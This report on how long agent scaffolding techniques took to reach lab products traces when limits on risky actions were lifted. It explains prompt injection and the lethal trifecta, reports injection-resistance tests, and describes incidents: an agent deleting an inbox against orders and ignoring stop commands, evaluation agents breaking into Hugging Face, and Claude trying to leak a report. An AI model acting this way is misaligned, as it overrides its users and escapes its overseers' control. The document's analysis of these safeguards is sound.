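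Three findings hold under all the rules tried here. The median lag stays between 6 and 18 months. None of the 13 techniques that were public first reached a lab product in less than about three months. The lags also vary far more than measurement error could explain, so a single "typical" figure would poorly predict the lag for the next technique. Labs can move faster when they copy each other, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's format for skills.

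A better estimate would need a list of techniques drawn up before anyone knew which ones labs would adopt, so that it also counted those that nobody adopted. Researchers could start by recording which techniques are now in Zaninotto's 246 repositories and the 116 projects that Boysel tracks, then check in a year or two how many have reached a lab product.

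## Why some techniques waited for years and others for months

Skills took 29 months to go from public code to a lab product, while accepting instructions from an outside chat app took four months. The table lists four possible reasons for such differences and the pattern of releases each would produce.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Cases to test it on |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: models had to become good enough first | Rival labs release similar products close together, soon after better models | Coding agents; memory that the model manages |
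| Caution: labs held techniques back because of the risks | Early versions carry limits that later disappear | Browser control; skills |
| Competition: labs release when others push them to | A popular open project or a rival's launch comes just before | Access through chat apps; AutoGPT's unattended loop |
| Co-training: labs gain by training models inside their own scaffold | Useful techniques move into the model, and outside scaffolds lose ground | Claude in Claude Code; GPT in Codex |

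Products can be slow to adopt a technique for one of these reasons and later adopt it because of another, so a case that fits one explanation doesn't rule out the others.

### Reliability

Coding agents fit the reliability explanation well. In spring 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved only 18% of its test problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI two months later. Google and OpenAI also released research agents two months apart in the winter of 2024–25.

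McAteer describes this history with two curves, one for the capability a scaffold needs and one for the capability models have. AutoGPT needed far more than GPT-4 had, since small errors ruin long tasks. Code editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot then needed less because a person directed the work. McAteer thinks that o1 made models more capable than their scaffolds required in late 2024, and that Claude Code was the first coding agent to take advantage of this. He adds that its team designed it for the next model, not the current one. A lab can do that because it knows what it is training, while an open-source developer has to wait for the release. But McAteer's curves have no units, so one could draw them to fit almost any launch date.

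Memory is harder to explain by model reliability. MemGPT worked well in October 2023 with GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. If reliability were the only obstacle, similar products should have followed within months. OpenAI started testing simple saved notes four months later, but Anthropic's memory tool, which is closer to MemGPT, took almost two years. The labs may have been waiting for customers to need it. Anthropic released its tool together with a way to clear old tool results from the prompt. Clearing them matters mostly for agents that work on one task for a long time, and few customers had such agents in 2023.

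A model could also be good enough for release while it still failed often. Anthropic released computer use when Claude still failed 85% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. The model had to be able to read a screenshot and click in the right place, but not reliably.

### Caution

OpenAI had a browsing agent in 2021, but the browser it gave ChatGPT in March 2023 could only retrieve pages. Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type, but left passwords and payment details to the user. OpenAI later allowed its agents to do more. This gradual expansion is consistent with OpenAI having held back browser control out of caution.

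Poor reliability could also explain most of these limits. A model that filled in forms in 2023 would often have filled them in wrongly, and a read-only browser is easier to build. A limit on something the model already does well is better evidence of caution. Operator's rule about passwords is a fair example, because typing a password is no harder than typing a search.

Concern about safety can also speed up a release, as in Anthropic's argument for launching computer use early.

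Of the techniques that have reached a lab product, skills took the longest, and caution doesn't explain the delay well. A folder of instructions gives an agent no new access, and Claude Code could already read files and run scripts when Anthropic launched Agent Skills. Caution probably matters more after a feature has been released as a preview. Claude Code's auto mode, which removes most approval requests, was available for more than four months before Anthropic announced that it would become the default.

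### Competition

Anthropic's customers wanted it to make its own version of OpenClaw, and it released Dispatch and Channels about seven weeks after OpenClaw became famous. Claude Code got a `/goal` command two weeks after Codex did. Both cases fit the explanation that competition speeds adoption.

AutoGPT became very popular in spring 2023, yet no lab responded with an agent that worked unattended. With OpenAI's Assistants API, released seven months later, developers had to decide what the agent should do next. Claude Code came almost two years after AutoGPT. In 2023 no lab had released a model that could do what AutoGPT's users wanted, but by 2026 Anthropic had working components that it could connect to a chat app. A popular project seems able to speed up the release of a product that a lab can already build, but not one that the lab's models can't yet support.

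Launches can also fit this prediction by coincidence. The OpenClaw chronology lists 12 more releases by the labs after Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its browser extension in November 2025. Seven of them came within about a month of the previous one, so most launches that year closely followed another, whether or not anyone was reacting. An internal schedule that a lab changed after a rival's announcement would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see one.

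### What a scaffold is worth

Co-training gives a lab an advantage only if the scaffold makes a large difference and the best scaffold depends on the model. Researchers have measured this difference in several ways.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements on different benchmarks into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. The calculation has four steps:

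1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the technique and measure the same model again.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that an unaided model would need to match the improved result.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer, for example, outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. Toolformer's gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold.

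Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved a model's performance as much as using over five times the training compute would. Preparing a model to use one typically took less than 1% of the compute used in its original training. The team ran no experiments and had low confidence in each estimate. A technique that matches 20 times the training compute on maths questions is worth less than that much extra training, because more training improves a model at almost everything.

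Tree search may have waited so long because it is expensive to run, a reason that is not among the four explanations. LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions, had a gain above 10 on short programming problems. But the cost estimates put its running cost at about 80 times the usual amount, and that of Tree of Thoughts at about 100 times. A lab pays for training once but pays the running cost on every request, so a lab whose product has millions of users has a strong reason to avoid such a technique.

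Scaffolds have become much more elaborate since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compared 18 models from four labs on eight agent benchmarks, in areas such as programming, browsing and scientific work. They used regression to find out whether the choice of model or scaffold explained more of the differences in accuracy.

The analysis first converted each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a point gained near the top of the scale often takes more improvement than one in the middle. On the logit scale, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. The analysis then predicted the results from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which together accounted for about half of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the identity of the model. The analysis was done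 in stages because most scaffolds in the data ran on only one benchmark, so a simpler regression could have attributed the effect of an easy benchmark to the scaffold.

The regression already includes price, so part of the effect of a strong but expensive model is attributed to its price. The finding is therefore about value for money, and does not mean that the scaffold matters more than the model for what an agent can do regardless of price.

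Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. The largest saving they found from switching scaffolds was a hundredfold, which equals roughly two years of progress at that rate. Their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, in which the model takes every action by writing Python. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Scaffolds built for a single benchmark may also do worse on ordinary work.

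A scaffold's effect also depended on the model. On GAIA, two models ranked in the same order only 58% of the time when the scaffold changed. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, however, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in six scaffolds on 106 tasks, such as repairing a program or writing a memo from a sales table and a company policy. An agent's score is the share of the task it completed multiplied by a rating of its working methods, or zero if it broke a security rule. NanoBot averaged 76.2, and OpenClaw, by far the most famous of the six scaffolds, averaged 52.4. Both figures are averages over all eight models, though McAteer presents them as results for one. Scores for completion alone ranged from 60.0 to 81.6, so the rating of working methods accounts for little of the gap.

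In Harness-Bench, stronger models' scores varied less from one scaffold to another. AgentScope's *PawBench v1.0* also reports that leading models were usually steadier, while one small Qwen model's score moved by 11.5 points when only the scaffold changed.

Costs often vary more across scaffolds than success rates do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks and found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. The share of tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had agents do the same job in an online code repository under seven scaffolds. Two minimal scaffolds completed every run and were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five. One small model finished the job under all seven, at costs that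 varied 139-fold. A lab can therefore have good reason to improve its scaffold even when the change solves no new tasks.

### The ARC-AGI-3 result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

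OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI already trained its models with both settings and used both in ChatGPT and Codex, so neither was a new technique. The low score shows how much worse a model can perform under conditions unlike its training. Differences in settings also complicate comparisons between labs. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but he accepts the practice if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

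A much stronger model gained just as clearly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a separate set of games that are not fully public. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with OpenAI's context features, which also cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

### Do labs gain from training in their own scaffolds?

Some techniques have moved into models, as the co-training explanation predicts. In 2023 models learned to write tool calls, in 2024 to correct their own reasoning, and in 2025 to run tests until they passed. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can go further by training Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. They noticed that Claude and Claude Code together did exceptionally well on one benchmark, but could not tell why from their data.

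In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether outside scaffolds fall behind. They ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in four outside scaffolds and ran each model in its own company's scaffold. The table gives scores out of 100, with an average calculated from their results.

| Benchmark | Model | Lab's own scaffold | Average of four outside scaffolds | Best outside scaffold |
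|---|---|---|---|---|
| General terminal use | Claude | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| General terminal use | GPT | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| Professional work | Claude | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Professional work | GPT | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Hard command-line tasks | Claude | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| Hard command-line tasks | GPT | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

The best outside scaffold beat the lab's own in four of the six comparisons, and Codex never gave GPT its highest score. This method favors the outside scaffolds, though, because it picks the best of four scaffolds after the results are in. The labs' own scaffolds beat the average outside scaffold in five of the six comparisons. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above that average, while Codex was always within two points of it.

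So Claude may benefit from co-training, but there is little sign that GPT does. Even Claude's advantage could come from careful scaffold design rather than special training. The samples are also small. On the hard command-line tasks, the best outside scaffold beat Codex by three tasks out of 63.

That scaffold was Pi, the minimal coding agent that Steinberger had put inside OpenClaw. On the hard tasks, Claude trailed GPT by 30 points in Pi but led it by 8 points in OpenHands. One difference is that Pi sets no default time limit on shell commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting for a result. Li and colleagues found that GPT set its own limits on most of its commands in Pi, which makes it better suited to a scaffold with few safeguards.

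Outsiders can also train a model for a scaffold if the model is open. Li and colleagues cite the Polar project, which used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model inside existing scaffolds. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen's own scaffold and 22.6 points in Codex. Training can apparently make up for much of a poor fit between a model and a scaffold.

### Will models absorb their scaffolds?

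McAteer expects labs to repeat a cycle in which they train a model inside a scaffold, the model learns to do part of the scaffold's work, and engineers delete the code it no longer needs. His examples include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI introduced as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, and a remark by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic that the Claude Code team had deleted 80% of its system prompt. McAteer thinks models could next take over memory, choosing tools and managing sub-agents. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), a blog post for developers, similarly predicts that almost all scaffold code will "dissolve into the next generation of models".

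Gundlach and colleagues considered this possibility and thought it less likely. They expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, but present this as a personal view. Their data cover too short a period to show a trend in either direction.

The shorter prompt shows that Claude needs fewer instructions, but the scaffold as a whole has grown. Claude Code gained skills, sub-agents, automatic permission checks and `/goal` within about a year, and the code that leaked in March 2026 contained about half a million lines.

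The steadier scores of strong models support McAteer, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that this steadiness depends on task difficulty. On general terminal tasks, Claude's and GPT's scores varied by 7 and 5 points across the four outside scaffolds, while those of three other models varied by 9 to 14. On the hard command-line tasks, Claude's scores varied by 27 points, more than any other model's, though the weakest model solved too few of these tasks for its scores to vary much. Better models may need less help with easy tasks but still depend heavily on the scaffold for tasks at the edge of their ability.

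Training a model to use a technique can even make it more dependent on its scaffold. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with compaction and retained reasoning, which the model could not supply itself, and it did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold provided neither.

Models can most easily absorb techniques for deciding what to do, such as checking a calculation or choosing the next search, but they can't absorb access to the outside world in the same way. A model can learn when to message the user about an email, but other software has to start the model, fetch the email and send the message. McAteer argues that permissions belong outside the model too, writing that a model "that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions". Both he and Gundlach and colleagues expect some of the scaffold to last, so they disagree less on this point than their predictions suggest.

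Outside developers also kept building scaffolds. *The best way to define a harness is as a “situated agent”* (2026) reports that a new coding scaffold appeared almost every day that August. One of them, from the data company Databricks, runs Claude Code, Codex and Pi as parts of a larger system. The number of new projects is weak evidence of how many people use them, but there would probably be fewer if outside scaffolds had stopped being useful.

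Models may also come to write the scaffolds. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent improve another's scaffold. The first agent read the records of completed tasks, looked for the causes of success and failure, and edited the second agent's prompts, tools and memory. Starting from very simple scaffolds, it produced agents that did better than human-designed ones across 13 test settings. Some useful edits were small. In the coding example, agents often submitted an empty set of changes by mistake, and adding a single check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points.

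GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own software when ARC Prize let it run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games. For a maze game, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to fight guards and predict patrols. Software that a model writes for itself during a task has no public first version or launch date, so its lag cannot be measured as it was for Huntley's script or OpenClaw's scheduler.

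## When product limits on risky actions were lifted

Labs have often limited risky actions at launch and relaxed the limits later. These limits are hard to track by product name because labs keep merging and renaming their agents, as when Operator became part of ChatGPT agent. It is easier to track one action at a time, such as submitting a form or making a payment, across all the products that offered it.

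### ChatGPT's limits in March 2023

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins, it strictly limited both of the tools it hosted itself. The browser could send only GET requests, which fetch web pages. Submitting a form usually takes a POST request, which sends data for the site to act on. ChatGPT could therefore use the browser to read about a hotel but not to book a room, post a review or open an account. OpenAI said this reduced the risks without eliminating them. Even a request to read a page gives the site some information.

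The other tool, the code sandbox, had no internet access, so a program ChatGPT wrote could not send a user's files elsewhere, download harmful software or attack another computer. It also could not fetch data or install a missing software package. OpenAI called this "the right initial tradeoff".

Plugins from other companies, such as Instacart and OpenTable, handled actions in the outside world, and each allowed only certain operations. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received, so OpenAI restricted risky plugin behaviour and gave users access gradually.

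Open-source developers did not wait. AutoGPT came out a week later and could run shell commands on a computer with an ordinary internet connection.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Many of these limits guard against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize her email, and one message might contain instructions to forward her private emails to a stranger. The model receives her request and the message as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish her instructions from the attacker's. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which a database runs data as commands.

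Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way:

1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It reads content that an attacker could have written.
3. It can communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. Willison usually recommends restricting the agent's outside connection, because an agent that can't see the user's files or read outside material is much less useful. But an agent with no outside connection can still follow a hidden instruction to delete files.

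By June 2025, Willison had listed many products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT in April 2023, its plugins a month later and Operator in February 2025. The companies fixed most of the flaws promptly, but new ones kept appearing. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the company's head of security called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement Willison quoted.

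OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how the trained model performed without the monitors and filters around it. In tests of the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time. It resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and pass on sensitive data, compared with 75% for the later version of Operator. OpenAI needed the monitors and filters because training alone did not stop the other third.

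### Running code with internet access

Like the 2023 sandbox, Codex's cloud agent had no internet access when it launched in May 2025. A setup script could go online to install software, but the connection closed before the agent took over. On 3 June, 18 days after launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access for the agent. Sam Altman warned of "complex tradeoffs" and said access would be off by default (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). Eighteen days is too short for better models to explain the change, so the original limit looks like caution or an unfinished setting.

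According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can allow every site or only listed ones, and can block all requests except those that read data. A preset list covers common sources of software. Willison counted 71 domains on it and pointed out that any of them might give an attacker a way to extract data.

ChatGPT agent, released that July, was more restricted in one respect. Its command line could only download images and certain datasets, such as official statistics, a return to the read-only rule of 2023. OpenAI had dropped that rule for the browser, which could submit forms.

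By January 2026, ordinary ChatGPT could install software packages. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that the packages came through a proxy, an intermediary server that OpenAI controlled. All other outgoing connections from the sandbox remained blocked. A separate tool could download a file, but only from an address that had already appeared in the conversation. OpenAI had not announced any of this, so it is uncertain when these features became available.

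ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, went much further. Willison tested it for *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026), published on 30 August. According to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), he found that its code could contact outside services and that every site seemed to be allowed by default. Ordinary ChatGPT's sandbox appeared to have lost the ability to install packages. Claude's equivalent had been online since September 2025 but could reach only a short list of sites.

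For agents that ran on a user's own computer, the early safeguard was user approval. From February 2025, Claude Code's commands could use the computer's internet connection once the user had approved them. Codex's cloud agent, by contrast, ran commands without asking but had no internet connection.

### From filling in forms to paying

In October 2024, Anthropic's computer use let developers build agents that could fill in forms, and in January 2025 OpenAI's Operator brought this to ordinary users. Operator could order groceries, but the user had to take over to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI trained it to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. It was supposed to refuse bank transactions. On email and financial sites, the user also had to watch it work.

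ChatGPT agent kept most of these rules. Its "watch mode" paused work on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of all actions that required it, although OpenAI thought flaws in the test made the second figure too low. The agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for the later version of Operator. Because trained refusals sometimes fail, they are a weaker limit than a browser that cannot send the request.

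Atlas let the agent work in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent clicks and types there as the user would, with the same data. This makes the agent more useful but also a more valuable target for attackers. Users can choose a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need their accounts.

In July 2026, ChatGPT Work was at first stricter than Operator had been 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that its remote browser could fill in forms on public pages but could not sign in or pay. A task stopped if it needed either.

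The ban on signing in lasted less than seven weeks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August. After another model checks the request for signs of deception, the user types the password into a separate form that the model doing the task cannot see. ChatGPT then stays signed in to the site for later tasks until the session expires. Notebookcheck points out that the saved session is the larger risk, because it gives access to the account without a password or second security code.

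A later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the agent can continue after the user closes the computer. It does not mention a watch mode like the one in ChatGPT agent. The agent pauses before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, including bookings and payments. It also asks before visiting a new site, unless the user chose a looser setting.

Purchasing has advanced less steadily. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2025. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed it on 4 March 2026. Fortune (2026) blames errors and a fee that put merchants off, so the removal is weak evidence about safety.

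In June 2026 OpenAI announced an arrangement with Visa under which users would link a card and set rules in advance, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted shops and which purchases need approval. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that agents could eventually pay without the user checking out each time, and that coding agents might buy their own computing power. A spending cap limits the loss from each mistake but also makes unsupervised payments possible.

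### Acting without approval

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command. Developers could turn these checks off with a setting whose name began with "dangerously". By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they received.

That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap between them and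 the classifier is very large.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, more than three years after AutoGPT introduced its continuous mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, the product goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

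The classifier also has to catch attacks. The evaluation company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of Codex, failed in 5.83% of runs. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with about 4% of scenarios working, and real attackers also search for weak points. In a separate test by Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

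Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, he asks for more independent tests and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do serious harm.

### Schedules, sub-agents and security testing

ChatGPT has had scheduled tasks since January 2025. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) explains that ChatGPT Work also lets each run use the agent's tools. A task can now start when a condition is met, such as a change the agent has been told to look for.

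Claude's Research feature used sub-agents only for research. Three months later, Claude Code allowed them for other tasks too. ChatGPT Work now runs several sub-agents at once for subscribers who pay $20 a month.

Agents that look for security flaws have had tighter access rules. PentestGPT, an open-source project from researchers in Singapore, has been available to anyone since spring 2023. OpenAI announced its security agent, Aardvark, on 30 October 2025 as a private beta for selected partners. Anthropic released a Claude Security plugin in the week of 20 July 2026. It scans the user's own code and prepares fixes that the user must apply.

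The table gives the earliest examples found for each affordance. Older open projects may exist, especially for schedules.

| Affordance | First open version | Early lab version and its main limit | When the limit went | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run code online | AutoGPT, March 2023 | Code Interpreter, March 2023: no internet | Optional in Codex, June 2025; open by default in ChatGPT Work by August 2026 | Ordinary ChatGPT apparently lost package installs |
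| Submit forms | natbot, September 2022 | ChatGPT's browser, March 2023: read-only | October 2024 for developers; January 2025 in Operator | None found |
| Use signed-in sites | Unknown | Operator, January 2025: user must watch on sensitive sites | ChatGPT Work, August 2026 | Work had no sign-in for its first seven weeks |
| Make purchases | natbot, September 2022, in principle | Operator, January 2025: user pays and approves | Approval still required in Work's browser | Instant Checkout withdrawn, March 2026 |
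| Act without approval of each step | AutoGPT, March 2023 | Claude Code, February 2025: asks before edits and commands | Preview, March 2026; default, August 2026 | None found |
| Run on a schedule | OpenClaw, December 2025 | ChatGPT, January 2025: few tools | Claude in Chrome, November 2025 | None found |
| Start other agents | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | Claude's Research, April 2025: research only | Claude Code, July 2025 | None found |
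| Test security | PentestGPT, spring 2023 | Aardvark, October 2025: selected partners | Claude Security plugin, July 2026 | None found |

ChatGPT's restriction to read-only browsing lasted 22 months, while Codex's ban on internet access lasted 18 days and Work's ban on signing in lasted 47 days. The two shorter limits applied to new products from a company that had already tried the affordance elsewhere. A launch restriction in such a product is therefore weak evidence that the affordance is far off.

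### What replaced the old limits

The lethal trifecta helps to show how much changed at OpenAI in about a year.

| Condition | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT Work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Connected apps and signed-in sites, but no ChatGPT memory | Connected apps, signed-in sites and a memory profile of the user |
| Content from strangers | The web, email and files | The web, email and files |
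| Outside communication | Forms in the browser; command line limited to certain downloads | Forms in the browser; code can apparently reach any site |

OpenAI had turned memory off in ChatGPT agent to keep attackers from extracting it, but Work receives a summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user at the start of each task. Willison found that Work met all three conditions and that OpenAI had not explained its defenses against prompt injection. He expected Work to use the same automatic review as Codex.

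Some of the newer safeguards are fixed rules in the scaffold. For example, ChatGPT may download only from addresses already seen in the conversation, and Claude's tool for reading web pages has a similar rule. Fixed rules can have gaps too. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer despite its rule. Anthropic then closed the gap.

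OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests that could transfer sensitive data, but hidden instructions can still affect an answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was for people at elevated risk and that it made ChatGPT less useful. Willison approves of the design but infers from its existence that the default settings don't provide robust protection.

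Other safeguards, such as auto mode, depend on a model's judgement, so they can handle situations that no one wrote a rule for. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site because an upload to a company drive had failed, and the classifier stopped it. But these safeguards sometimes fail, whereas an agent in a sandbox without a network connection can't send the report. The labs have mostly replaced limits on agents' abilities with checks on their actions before they take them.

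### Two incidents in 2026

In February 2026 the AI researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting her inbox anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and messages, in which she told it to stop several times over a few minutes. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

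The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the scaffold compacted the conversation, and the summary left out her approval rule, which existed only as text in the context window. A scaffold that blocked deletions until she pressed a button would have still enforced the rule after compaction.

In the second incident, in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had not meant to give the agents this access, so this was a failure of isolation rather than an early product test. In the same month, ChatGPT Work's browser could not sign in to a website. Public release dates show when customers got an affordance, but a lab's internal systems may have had it earlier, whether or not the lab intended it.

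## Forecasting when dangerous affordances will be deployed

When AutoGPT came out in March 2023, anyone who read its code could see that a lab might one day sell an agent that ran shell commands without approval, but not whether this would take six months or three years. The preview of Claude Code's auto mode came almost exactly three years later. Forecasters can use the time that past techniques took to reach commercial products to estimate a rough probability that a new one will be deployed by a given date.

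### A method in five steps

1. Name the affordance so precisely that two people reading the same release notes would agree on whether it had arrived. "Agents can spend money" is too vague. "An agent can make a card payment of up to $50 without asking the user, at least in preview" would do.
2. Date the first usable open version.
3. Choose comparable cases before looking up their lags. For payments, other actions that are hard to undo make better comparisons than search or note-taking.
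4. Estimate how widely those lags vary, and include techniques that are still waiting.
5. Adjust the estimate for model reliability, announced plans, hires and legal limits.

For step 4, the simplest assumption is that a waiting technique has the same chance of reaching a product every month, however long it has already waited. If *m* is the median lag, the chance of a release within the next *t* months is:

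P(release within *t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

Half of the techniques are still waiting after *m* months, a quarter after 2*m*, and so on.

| Median lag | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 11 months | 17% | 31% | 53% | 78% |
| 18 months | 11% | 21% | 37% | 60% |

The median lag for scaffolding techniques is between 6 and 18 months, depending on the counting rules. That range alone can double the forecast probability of deployment within 12 months, from 37% to 75%.

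The formula fails when a release has to wait for a better model. Suppose the first model that can do a task reliably comes out in 15 months, and labs then typically need two months to build the product. The true chance of a release in the next 12 months is close to zero, but the formula with an 18-month median gives 37%. In the three months after the model comes out, the true chance is about 65%, but the formula gives 11%.

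A forecaster who suspects that a technique is waiting for a better model can estimate separately when that model will arrive and how long a product will take to follow. If there is a 60% chance of a good enough model within six months, and the median time from model to product is four months, the chance of a release within a year is at least 39%. One strong model can also make several techniques workable at once, so releases tend to cluster.

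The other adjustments in step 5 require judgement. OpenAI's arrangement with Visa makes unsupervised payments more likely, but the company has already withdrawn one payment feature, Instant Checkout. Steinberger's move to OpenAI before Dots suggests that a hire can be an early sign, though one example is little basis for deciding how much weight to give hires.

### Testing the formula on 2025 and 2026

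An analyst at the end of 2024 could have based a forecast on ten of the techniques in this history. Five had reached a lab product, after 4, 8, 18, 18 and 25 months. Sub-agents had not reached one after 21 months, nor had skills after 19, tree search after 19, memory that the model manages after 14, or coding agents after 9.

If the arrival rate is constant, its best estimate is the number of arrivals divided by the total months of waiting, including waits that haven't ended. That gives 5 arrivals in 155 months, or one every 31 months. The median wait is 0.69 times 31 months, or about 21.5 months.

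| Forecast made at the end of 2024 | Expected arrivals | Actual arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| The five waiting techniques, by the end of 2025 | 1.6 | 4 |
| The same five, by early December 2026 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Three techniques first published in 2025, by early December 2026 | 1.1 | 3 |

The forecast expected techniques to arrive more slowly than they did. It gave each of the five techniques that had not yet reached a commercial product a 32% chance of doing so in 2025, and four did. If 32% had been right and the five cases were independent, four or more would have arrived only about 4% of the time. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.39 for 2025. Lower is better, and a constant 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The forecast to December 2026 scored 0.24, slightly better than a constant 50%.

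All four products arrived between February and October 2025, soon after the first reasoning models. The formula doesn't account for this kind of clustering. An analyst who had raised each forecast to 60% because of o1 would have scored 0.20 for 2025.

The formula would have scored better in a real test, because an analyst in 2024 would probably have included ideas that no lab has adopted since, and low forecasts for those would have been right.

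Fitting the formula to all 13 techniques that were public before they reached a lab product gives a median of about 13 months, which is a better starting point for a new forecast.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some open projects let an agent change its own scaffold between runs. This is risky because the scaffold contains the permission checks, spending limits and stopping rules. An agent that can edit all of it could weaken these controls, even by accident while trying to finish more tasks.

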